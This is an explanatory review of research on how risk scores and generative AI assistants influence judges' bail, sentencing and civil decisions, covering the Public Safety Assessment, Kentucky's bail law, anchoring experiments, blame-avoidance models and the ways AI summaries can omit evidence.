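# How AI decision-support systems influence judges, and whether awareness of that influence makes judges more critical

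## What decision-support systems give a judge, and how their influence is measured

A decision-support system is software that gives a judge a score, a recommendation, a summary or a draft while the judge makes the decision. American criminal courts use these systems mostly when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial and at sentencing. More recently, judges have also started using generative assistants, which are built on large language models and can answer questions and write summaries or drafts. The output of any of these systems can change what a judge decides, and much law and court policy relies on the hope that judges who know this will stay critical of it. Whether that hope is justified depends partly on how much the output changes decisions, which is hard to measure.

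### From recorded facts to an order

Dane County, Wisconsin, tried out the older kind of decision-support system in bail hearings. The judge at these hearings chooses between a signature bond, under which the arrested person signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. By law, the judge must consider the risk that the person will miss court and the risk of a new crime, along with other matters such as ties to the community. The county's tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, uses recorded facts about a defendant to produce risk scores, which are estimates of those two risks.

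Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for theft. He already has a charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date in the past two years. He has no felony or violent conviction and has never been sentenced to jail or prison. Staff look up these facts and add up points for each of three outcomes. The points come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool.

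| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 at arrest | not used | 2 | not used |
| Current charge not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Nothing else on record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
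| What the judge sees | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

The scoring is coarse, and small differences in the record can change the result. If the police had arrested the same man after his twenty-third birthday, he would have had two fewer points, and his new-arrest score would have been 4 instead of 5. If the prosecutor changed the charge from theft to robbery, his violent-arrest total would rise to 4 and the printout would show a violence flag.

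Scoring staff also make choices that a judge cannot see in a score such as "5". Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tries to settle these choices in advance. Staff may use only adult administrative records, and nothing the person says in an interview. A charge in a deferred prosecution programme counts as pending, two violent charges from a single incident count as two violent convictions, and an out-of-state conviction of unclear grade normally counts as a misdemeanor.

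A recommendation is an action that the system proposes, such as release or detention, and it takes a policy to turn scores into one. Dane County used a formula called the Decision-Making Framework. According to Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, it combines the three scores with considerations such as the county's resources and its tolerance of risk, and yields either "signature bond" or "cash bail". Other places use a table called the Release Conditions Matrix, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, in *How the PSA Works*, tells local officials to develop before they start using the PSA. So the man's scores of 4 and 5 could lead to a recommendation of a signature bond in one county and something stricter in another.

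The judge then receives a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes hears from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job, family and years in the area, or from the prosecutor with more about the arrest or the record. The judge may accept the recommendation, modify it or ignore it, and an order that departs from it is called an override.

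An override may or may not be well founded. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, divides what goes into a judge's prediction into three parts: recorded facts, which the tool also uses; case-specific facts missing from the tool's data, such as expressions of remorse; and noise, such as the judge's fatigue. A judge who overrides the tool may be acting on the remorse or on the fatigue, and the order alone does not show which.

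COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) also gives judges risk scores, but outsiders cannot recalculate them because Equivant, the private company that supplies it, publishes little about how it works. *Believing or doubting*, Barot's (2024) review for the French data protection authority, describes a set of questions about criminal history, behaviour and personal characteristics, including social relationships and ethnicity. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, write that risk instruments do not use race as a predictor. Both could be right if the questionnaire records ethnicity and the formula leaves it out. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found that something close to a simple weighted sum reproduces it. A defence lawyer can check a PSA score by hand during the hearing. With COMPAS, the lawyer can dispute an answer but cannot show how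 it affected the score, a difficulty that came before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in the Loomis case.

Neither tool has much in common with what people now call AI. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a classical statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one crime-risk tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The tools are also only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, which found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. If one released person was later rearrested and another was not, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the rearrested person as riskier about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A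 judge therefore has good reason to give the scores some weight but not to rely on them alone.

### What a generative assistant supplies instead

*Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu's article in the Washington Post, describes how several judges use AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, usually begins preparing for a hearing by giving the court filings to an AI tool, which returns a timeline of the case and the parties' claims. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks AI for the controlling authorities on a point of California law. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, asks AI whether the law supports what the parties have pleaded, and gets close to a yes-or-no answer. All three also use AI to help draft rulings, and say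 they reach their decisions before drafting.

The PSA has nine inputs and a few dozen possible outputs, whereas an assistant takes whatever the judge uploads and returns prose that depends on how the judge words the question. Some of that prose is close to a recommendation, such as an answer to Patterson's question about whether a claim is good law. Much of it only selects and arranges material, but selection can be enough to change a ruling. Rodriguez described uploading all the evidence in a hypothetical age-discrimination case and asking for statements that appear discriminatory. A judge who works from such a list may never read a remark that the tool left out. If judges really do settle the outcome before they ask for a draft, the draft cannot have changed the outcome, though it may still change the reasons given. The timeline and the research came earlier, so they could have changed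 the outcome.

Most legal tools link to the cases they cite, so a judge can read those cases, but the links don't reveal relevant cases that the tool left out. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which the legal research tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, had to correct filings that contained false quotations and citations to nonexistent cases. They attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

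### How many judges use them

The best count so far of judges' AI use covers American federal judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in four kinds of court, of whom 112 replied. Over 60% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common tools were the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database (38.4%), and ChatGPT (28.6%).

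It is less clear how many judges use AI when deciding cases. Thirty per cent reported using it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents, but only 4.5% to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions" (five and two of the 110 judges who answered). Legal research also informs decisions, even if a judge does not report it that way. The answers also varied with the wording of the question. On the list of tools, 38.4% of judges marked "never" for every tool, yet 51% said in reply to a later question that they did not use AI in their work. Fifteen of the judges who said this had earlier reported using at least one of the listed tools, including three who did so weekly.

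Only 22.3% of the sampled judges responded, so the headline figures need to be read with care. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of plus or minus 9 percentage points, which covers random sampling error but not possible bias from the 390 judges who did not respond. If none of those 390 had ever used an AI tool, the true share in the sample would be about 14%, and if all of them had, about 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but the data don't show where between them the true share lies. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer, or judges who use it may have preferred not to admit it. Only six appeals judges replied, and the study did not cover state judges, who make up most of the American judiciary.

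Judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, and several wrote that they did not know what their staff did with it. A judge can therefore read AI output in a law clerk's memo with no particular reason to suspect it is there. Most judges (61%) said that court administrators had offered no AI training or that they were unsure whether any had been offered.

Courts are adding AI tools. In March 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a one-year pilot, limited to certain civil motions, of an assistant for judges built by the start-up Learned Hand. In June 2026, the government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court in England and Wales, where the backlog stood at 80,200 cases at the end of 2025. Published accounts differ on who will use them. The Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* promises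 help with "research and case analysis" for "legal professionals" and staff, after trials in highly controlled environments. The tool it names specifically for judges is a scheduling tool that finds cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings. But Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* reported that judges would receive assistants to help prepare criminal cases, and LBC's *AI assistants to be rolled out to Crown Courts* reported that trials would precede use "by judges and lawyers". Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* reported that earlier in the year the justice secretary, David Lammy, had promised a pilot of AI for judges and legal advisers in the magistrates' courts.

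Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, argues that such tools do more than support judges. He told Legal Futures that a model that does research and case analysis may not be deciding anything, "but it is shaping the decisions that human decision-makers make" (*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*). His own experiment tested AI models in the role of judge, so his claim is a reasonable hypothesis about human judges, not a finding.

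### What counts as influence, and when it is a fault

Influence is the difference between what a judge decides with the system's output and what the same judge would have decided without it. It can improve a decision when the output is better than the judge's initial view, and a judge who never moves towards the output loses that benefit. Researchers call the ideal "appropriate reliance", which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

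Automation bias occurs when people make mistakes because they trust an automated system instead of checking for themselves. Following the system's wrong advice is an error of commission. For example, if a clerk pulls the record of another man with the same name and the system recommends cash bail, the judge might impose it even though the papers in the file show the mix-up. Missing a problem that the system did not flag is an error of omission. The PSA uses nothing from the police affidavit except the charge, so it does not flag a threat described there, and a judge reassured by a low score may skim past it.

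Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, giving automated advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. Barot describes forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants, who were not judges, preferred human forecasts after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, even when the human error rate was up to twice as high. The same person can be prone to both failures, trusting a tool too much until they first see it make a mistake and too little afterwards.

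Anchoring is a narrower effect, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their later numerical judgement towards it, even when the number is irrelevant. It can happen even if the person doesn't trust the system or has no opinion about it. Barot notes that showing the recommendation before the person has formed a view can encourage anchoring, as when a bail judge gets the printout at the start of the hearing.

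These definitions don't specify how the output moved the judge, which matters to a court as much as how far. Suppose the printout lists a missed court date that the judge had overlooked, and the judge sets bail because of it. That is persuasion by a reason, which the judge could state in open court and the defence could answer. Suppose instead that the judge would have set a signature bond, but sees "5 out of 6" and settles on cash without being able to say what changed. The number may have acted as an anchor, shifting the decision without supplying a reason. A judge who knows roughly how accurate the tool is and treats the score as one piece of evidence falls between these cases. That judge is also responding to a reason, even without being able to retrace the calculation. One can separate the cases, at least in principle, by asking whether the shift would have been just as large if the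 judge had known that the number was arbitrary. An anchor would still have some effect, whereas evidence would have none.

Assessing whether a judge relied on a tool appropriately requires knowing whether the decision was right, and bail cases provide only some of that information. The court learns whether a released defendant returns, but not whether a detained defendant would have returned. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat this gap, known as the selective labels problem, as the main obstacle to telling whether a tool improves decisions. Measuring influence is easier because it only requires comparing decisions with each other.

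### Two measures

A judge decides a case once, either with the system's output or without it, so researchers can't observe both decisions and compare them directly. They work around this differently for numerical decisions than for yes/no decisions.

For a number, such as a prison term, they can ask for a judgement, show the advice, and ask again:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

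A judge who would give 24 months sees a recommendation of 36 and settles on 30. The judge has moved 6 of the 12 months toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 6/12, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice changed nothing, 1 means the judge adopted it outright, and a negative value means the judge moved away from it.

Where a true answer exists, as with a forecast, one can also calculate the ideal weight for the advice. Let J be the judge's average squared error and S the system's. If neither tends to err high or low and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average of their estimates gives the system's a weight of J / (J + S). If they are equally accurate, that weight is 0.5. If the system has half the judge's squared error, it is two thirds, so a judge who gives the advice 0.3 shows algorithm aversion and one who gives it 0.9 relies on it too much. Independence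 is doubtful when judge and system read the same criminal record. A sentence also has no true value in this sense, so the 0.5 in the example measures the size of the shift, not whether it was a mistake.

Weight of advice becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first judgement: a judge who goes from 24 months to 26 after advice of 25 scores 2. An average of 0.5 could describe a group who all moved halfway towards the advice, or a group in which half ignored it and half copied it. People also change their minds on a second look with no advice at all, so experiments need a comparison group that reconsiders without advice. The most serious concern for courts is that the measure requires a first judgement on record, and Barot points out that someone who has already decided may find it hard to change. A bail judge who sees the score before deciding has made no such commitment, so experiments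 of this design may understate the influence on that judge.

For a yes/no decision, the measure compares two groups of cases:

influence = agreement rate when the advice is shown − agreement rate when it is computed but withheld

Both groups of cases came from Dane County. Staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not see which number was next, so the two groups were alike except for whether the judge received the PSA. The judge's order matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge received it and 69.9% when the judge did not, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

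A high agreement rate does not by itself show that the software influenced the judge. The judge agreed with its recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was shown, but also in about 70% of cases when it was withheld. Part of that agreement comes from the popularity of one answer. In the withheld group, the judge chose a signature bond in 74.8% of cases and the software recommended one in 63.5%, so random decisions at those rates would still have agreed about 57% of the time (0.748 × 0.635 for signature bonds, plus 0.252 × 0.365 for cash bail). Most of the remaining agreement presumably reflects facts that both took into account, since a pending charge and a string of missed court dates look bad to a judge and score badly on the PSA. Any court that reports how often its judges follow a tool would also need to know how often they would have made the same decisions without it to measure the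 tool's influence.

The difference in agreement is also an incomplete measure of influence. It is a net figure, so if the printout moved the judge towards the recommendation in some cases and prompted an override in others, the effects would offset each other. It doesn't capture a change in bail from $500 to $5,000, because both count as cash bail. A judge who sees the scores in half of all cases may also learn their pattern and apply it in the other half, which would shrink the measured difference. In the even-numbered cases, the judge received a summary of the defendant's criminal history along with the scores and the recommendation, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole printout and can't show whether the judge followed the scores or relied on the criminal history.

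## How a score or recommendation shifts a judge's decision

A judge who changes a bail order after seeing a score may have learned something from it. The judge may also have been swayed by the number unintentionally, trusted it because a computer produced it, or worried about how it would look if a release against the recommendation went badly. Several of these can affect the same order, and agreement rates like Dane County's don't distinguish between them. The differences matter because a judge who knows about the influence can do much more about some of them than about others.

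### The score as information

Until June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky had risk scores but no recommendations, so decisions from that period can show what a score does alone. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant being booked into jail, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the person and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could also mention a risk level, which came from a points checklist broadly similar to the PSA. A total of 0 to 5 points meant "low", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". Judges heard the level but not the points.

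Because of this rounding, the judge hears "low" for a defendant with 5 points and "moderate" for one with 6, even though their records are similar. Albright used this cutoff to measure how the label affects a defendant's chance of lenient bail, which means release without any requirement to post money. A "low" label instead of a "moderate" one raised that chance by an estimated 7.9 percentage points before June 2011 and by 9.9 points afterwards.

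A judge who responds in this way isn't necessarily making a mistake. A judge who knows only that a defendant is "moderate" should assume the risk of a typical moderate-risk defendant, which is higher than that of a typical low-risk one. The coarse label causes the unfairness, because the judge can't know that this defendant missed the lower category by a single point. The label is still evidence, and a judge can give it more or less weight after learning how accurate it is.

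### Numbers that carry no information

In "Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences", Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested whether an anchor affects legal professionals who know it is arbitrary. In *Blind or Biased?*, Englich (2006) describes their method.

In one experiment at an educational conference, the participants were practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, together with the relevant passages of the penal code, and then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. The instructions stated clearly that the demand was randomly generated and reflected no judicial expertise. Participants marked it as too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge. Their sentences ranged from acquittal to 12 months on probation, and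 those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences than those who saw the three-month demand.

Some participants in the first study may not have believed that the number was random, so in a follow-up the researchers had junior lawyers throw dice to produce the prosecutor's demand and write the result on their own questionnaires. The dice were loaded to give either three or nine. Although 79% of the lawyers said that the demand was not relevant to their sentence, those with the higher demand gave longer sentences. The sentences ranged from one to 12 months.

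The participants who threw dice had only begun to practise in criminal courts, so the evidence from experienced judges comes from the conference experiment and related studies. In one, a journalist asked judges whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than either one year or three years. In another, a courtroom spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" Sentences moved towards the suggestion in both. Experience did not reduce the effect. According to Englich, experienced judges' sentences were just as biased as those of junior lawyers, and the only difference was that the judges felt much more certain about them.

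All these participants decided fictitious cases on paper, with no defendant present and no prospect of appeal. Englich also cites analyses of real court files in which judges' sentences closely tracked what prosecutors had asked for. This correlation is limited evidence of anchoring, because a competent prosecutor asks for a harsher sentence in a more serious case, and the judge sees the same facts.

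Strack and Mussweiler use selective accessibility to explain why a lawyer's sentence would follow a number that the lawyer considers irrelevant. To decide whether nine months is too high, a judge briefly considers whether nine months could be right, and this brings to mind facts that fit it, such as the eleven earlier thefts. A judge considering three months is more likely to think of how little the woman took. These facts are then the easiest to recall when the judge chooses a sentence, so they count for more. By then the number itself is no longer part of the judge's reasoning. The judge is thinking about true and relevant facts of the case, which feel like the reasons for the sentence.

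A competing explanation is that the number itself stays in the mind. Englich points out that this cannot explain why anchoring depends on what the number measured. If people compare a figure with the height of a building, for instance, it should affect their estimate of the building's width less than their estimate of its height, although the number is equally fresh in their minds. Selective accessibility explains the difference, because the comparison brings to mind facts about height, which are little help in estimating width.

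Applying these findings to AI scores requires assumptions that the experiments didn't test. Most of the anchors were sentence lengths, in the same units as the judge's answer. A risk score of "5 out of 6" isn't in months, and the choice between a signature bond and cash bail isn't a number. If selective accessibility is right, a risk score should affect the judge's own estimate of risk more than the sentence or bail amount. Software that proposes a prison term would be much closer to what Englich and colleagues tested. Participants in the shoplifting experiments also had to compare the number with their own view before they answered, whereas a bail judge may only glance at the printout.

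The closest thing to a field test comes from sentencing guidelines, which legislatures use to structure judges' choice of sentence. Albright describes a 2012 study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl used cases where the guideline recommendation had been miscalculated. The mistaken recommendations changed the sentences that judges imposed. But the judges presumably thought the recommendations were correct, so they may have followed them as evidence or out of respect for the guidelines, without any anchoring.

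### Advice from a machine

People may also give a score extra weight because a machine produced it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what they called algorithm appreciation: lay people making numerical estimates and forecasts relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion instead, but their participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that people who made forecasts professionally relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, so the result may not apply to judges.

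Sentencing calls for moral judgement as well as prediction, so people might prefer a human adviser for it. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments that tested this with 1,735 and 1,731 members of the Japanese public acting as jurors. In Japan, lay judges sit with professional judges and help decide both the verdict and the sentence. In the first experiment, participants read about a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep. Half read that she had endured his violence for years, and half that she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a defendant had killed his mother, who had terminal cancer in the version with mitigating circumstances.

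Participants then saw recommendations from two advisers. In the first experiment, one was a veteran judge and the other an AI trained on a large body of case law, and both had the same information about the defendant. In every case, one recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants gave their own answer on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). The researchers expected participants to side with the human judge when there were mitigating circumstances, on the theory that people doubt a machine's ability to weigh them. Participants showed no preference for the judge or the AI in either experiment.

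The design can't show that either the judge or the AI influenced participants, so it doesn't establish that the AI influenced them as much as the judge did. Suppose the judge's opinion moves participants J points towards what the judge recommends, and the AI's opinion moves them A points towards what the AI recommends. When the judge favours prison, the combined shift towards prison is J − A, and when the AI favours prison, it is A − J. The difference between the groups is 2 × (J − A), which is zero if both opinions move people by two points or if participants ignore both. A group that saw no advice would have shown whether the opinions had any influence.

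An experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, described by Watamura and colleagues, suggests that human and AI advisers both have some influence. Citizens acting as jurors in a robbery-homicide case deferred to sentencing requests from a human expert and from an AI, though more to the human when they wanted a heavier sentence.

None of these experiments used judges. The most relevant result from judges is Englich's report that experienced trial judges were strongly influenced by a proposed sentence even when the "prosecutor" was a first-year computer science student. If judges move towards a number proposed by someone with no legal training, a computer may not need special prestige to influence them. It is not known whether a computer would influence them more than a person would.

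### The cost of disagreeing

Even a judge who understands the advice perfectly can follow it too often. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show how with a mathematical model in which a judge must either detain a defendant or release them and risk that they miss court or commit a crime. The judge has "recommendation-dependent preferences", which means that the advice changes both what the judge believes about the defendant and how bad a mistake feels.

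Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that a released defendant will cause trouble. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, which is detaining someone who would have caused none, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, which is releasing someone who does. Now suppose that the system recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and it goes badly, the judge also suffers some extra blame, d. The expected costs are:

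detain: (1 − p) × c_FP

release: p × (c_FN + d)

The judge detains when releasing costs more, which happens when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN + d)

If both basic costs are 1 and there is no extra blame, the judge detains when the risk is above 1/2. If the extra blame, d, is also 1, the threshold falls to 1/3. Suppose the judge has taken the recommendation into account and puts a defendant's risk at 40%. Without the extra blame, release has an expected cost of 0.4 and detention 0.6, so the judge releases. With it, the expected cost of release rises to 0.8 and the judge detains, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 40%.

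The recommendation can also change p, which is how advice helps, but moving the threshold does harm. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as d grows, judges follow the recommendation more and their decisions get worse by the court's own standard, which counts only the two basic costs. Judges act less on information the system lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. In some settings, the court would do better with no recommendation. The harm occurs mostly in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure how a defendant will behave doesn't fear making a mistake.

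The extra blame, d, could come from other people, since a release that ends in a crime attracts more scrutiny if an official document advised against it. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive d from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A judge who treats the recommended action as the default will compare the outcome with what following the recommendation would have brought. If losses relative to that default feel λ times as large as gains, then d = (λ − 1) × c_FN. A judge who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would have the d of 1 in the example above, even if nobody else found out about the recommendation.

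Release recommendations could have a similar effect in the other direction, by making it worse for a judge to detain someone unnecessarily. McLaughlin and Spiess expect that effect to be weaker in practice, because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. They propose that the system recommend detention less often, or give no recommendation when it is least certain.

All of this is theory, and there is little direct evidence that judges fear such blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. But he was a prosecutor, not a judge. Albright also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges make harsher decisions after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of blame could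 explain this, but so could judges simply having violent crime on their minds.

### When Kentucky added recommendations

Kentucky offers better evidence, because the state changed the advice without changing the scores. From 8 June 2011, a law called House Bill 463 recommended lenient bail for every defendant with a low or moderate risk level, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Pretrial officers calculated the levels as before. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, even just a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk".

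Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones before and after the new law, and estimated that the recommendation raised lenient bail by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges already had access to the risk levels before the law, which suggests that the recommendation influenced them beyond the prediction it conveyed. They still departed from the recommendation in roughly half of the cases where it applied.

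Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. A score of 13 brought a recommendation of lenient bail, and a score of 14 did not. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to give lenient bail just below the line than just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, compared with a lenient-bail rate of 16% for defendants who scored 14.

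The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges hearing the levels for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. If judges had always heard the levels, the gap in their decisions at that line should have been the same before and after the law. It grew from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9 ≈ 0.8). Allowing for the other 20%, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40% for defendants near the line where the recommendation changed.

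A simpler check supports the same conclusion. For defendants who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors, a "low risk" label gives a judge almost no new information. Yet lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

So the recommendation influenced judges in a way that the prediction can't explain. Albright attributes this to reduced liability, because a judge who releases someone on the legislature's advice can point to that advice if the release goes wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess's model is similar, but in the worked example advice to detain increases the judge's loss from a failed release, whereas in Kentucky advice to release would have reduced it. If both types of error start with a loss of 1 and the advice reduces the loss from a failed release to 0.5, the threshold for detention rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

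The data fit that account but don't prove it, because they record what judges did and not why. The recommendation came from a statute, and a conscientious judge may have read it as the legislature's view of how much risk the public should accept. The legislature was certainly asking for more lenient bail. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4 points, instead of below 14. A judge who deferred to that policy would have acted the same way as one who wanted protection from blame. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was convenient, since they then didn't have to give a reason.

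The Kentucky result has limits. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. Under House Bill 463, which ran to about 150 pages, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, though Albright dropped those offences from the sample. A recommendation from a software company might carry less authority than one from a legislature. The Kentucky recommendations all favoured leniency, so the result doesn't show how strongly judges respond to advice to detain.

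More lenient bail orders don't necessarily mean fewer people in jail, either. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The findings may differ partly because Albright counted initial bail orders, and a defendant who can pay money bail goes home whether or not the judge requires it.

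### What awareness could change

If a judge treats the score as information, knowing how often the system errs should work much as courts hope. A judge who thought a tool was highly accurate and learns that it is only moderately accurate has a reason to give it less weight, and can do so deliberately. But a warning about errors could also make the judge overcorrect and ignore useful advice.

Anchoring should be much harder to correct. The participants who threw the dice knew the number was arbitrary, and most said it was irrelevant, but it still influenced them. Selective accessibility offers an explanation. A judge can disregard the number and still be left with the facts it brought to mind, which are legitimate grounds for a sentence. On this account, looking for facts that point the other way should help more than distrusting the number. Englich also cites laboratory experiments by Wilson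 and colleagues, outside the courts, in which forewarning people about anchoring did not reduce it.

Reminding judges that the advice comes from a fallible machine should help only if they were deferring to it because it came from a machine. Lay people in the Japanese experiments showed little sign of such deference, but judges may differ. A generative assistant complicates this because its written argument may persuade a judge regardless of who or what wrote it.

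Awareness does least to reduce the effect of blame. The judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model knows exactly how reliable the recommendation is and still follows it too often, because knowing this doesn't remove the penalty the judge is trying to avoid. Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 45%, partly because the system recommends detention, then lowers the estimate to 38% after a training course shows that the system is less accurate than it seemed. With equal costs and no extra blame, the threshold for detention is 50%, so the judge would release the defendant both before and after the course. If the extra blame, d, is 1, the threshold is 33%, so the judge detains the defendant both times, despite being more sceptical of the system after the course.

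A court could reduce that kind of pressure by showing the recommendation only to the judge. Nobody could then blame the judge for overriding it, so d should fall, except for any part that comes from the judge's own loss aversion. Keeping the recommendation private would not weaken an anchoring effect.

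## How generated text persuades a judge

A bail judge who distrusts a risk score can ignore it and decide from the rest of the file. That is harder for a judge who has read an AI summary instead of the file, because what the judge knows about the case comes from the summary. A generative assistant can influence a decision without ever recommending an outcome, by selecting the facts, framing the question, offering reasons or supplying the wording of the ruling.

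There is little direct evidence of how often generated text persuades judges. The only experiment on how generated summaries or drafts affect the decisions of working judges seems to be a trial in Pakistan of an assistant called JudgeGPT. Most of the evidence comes from lay people who read legal arguments or discussed politics with an AI, and from a few rulings in which somebody noticed AI errors.

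### From the file to the ruling

Suppose a landlord asks a court to evict a tenant who has stopped paying rent. The tenant replies that she withheld the rent because nobody repaired her broken boiler. The file is 300 pages long, so the judge asks an AI assistant for a summary before the hearing and a draft order after it.

The summary lists the missed payments and the landlord's statement that he knew nothing about the boiler. It omits two emails in which the tenant complained to his letting agent. Nothing in the summary is false, but the omission can reverse the judge's view of the facts. Say the judge starts with even odds that the landlord knew. His denial halves those odds, and each email, treated as a separate piece of evidence, doubles them:

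whole file: 1 × 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or a 67% chance that he knew

summary: 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, or a 33% chance that he knew

A judge who reasons perfectly from the summary will therefore think the landlord probably didn't know, even though the evidence in the file makes it likely that he did.

The summary also has to state the issue, and its wording can favour one side. Asking whether the tenant has paid the rent produces a quick answer against her, while asking whether she was entitled to withhold it leaves the case open. Sometimes the judge's own request frames the issue. *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026) describes a 2023 bail hearing in a murder case, which a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court interrupted to ask ChatGPT about bail law where an assault involved cruelty. The judge denied bail and disclosed the exchange in the written order.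 An answer to that question will be mostly about cruelty, so it could have strengthened a concern the judge already had, though it is impossible to know whether it did.

When a judge asks an AI assistant for analysis, it returns reasons, which a score can't provide. A judge who settles on cash bail after seeing "5 out of 6" still has to find a justification, whereas three fluent paragraphs about a tenant's failure to report a fault already supply one. In the anchoring experiments with German lawyers, the number seems to have influenced them by bringing certain facts to mind. A memo can state such facts and arrange them into an argument.

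The draft order then turns the summary's gaps into findings. If the summary left out the emails, an assistant could naturally write, "The tenant gave no notice of any defect." Judges can also test their reasons by writing them out, and a judge who edits a finished draft may never do that.

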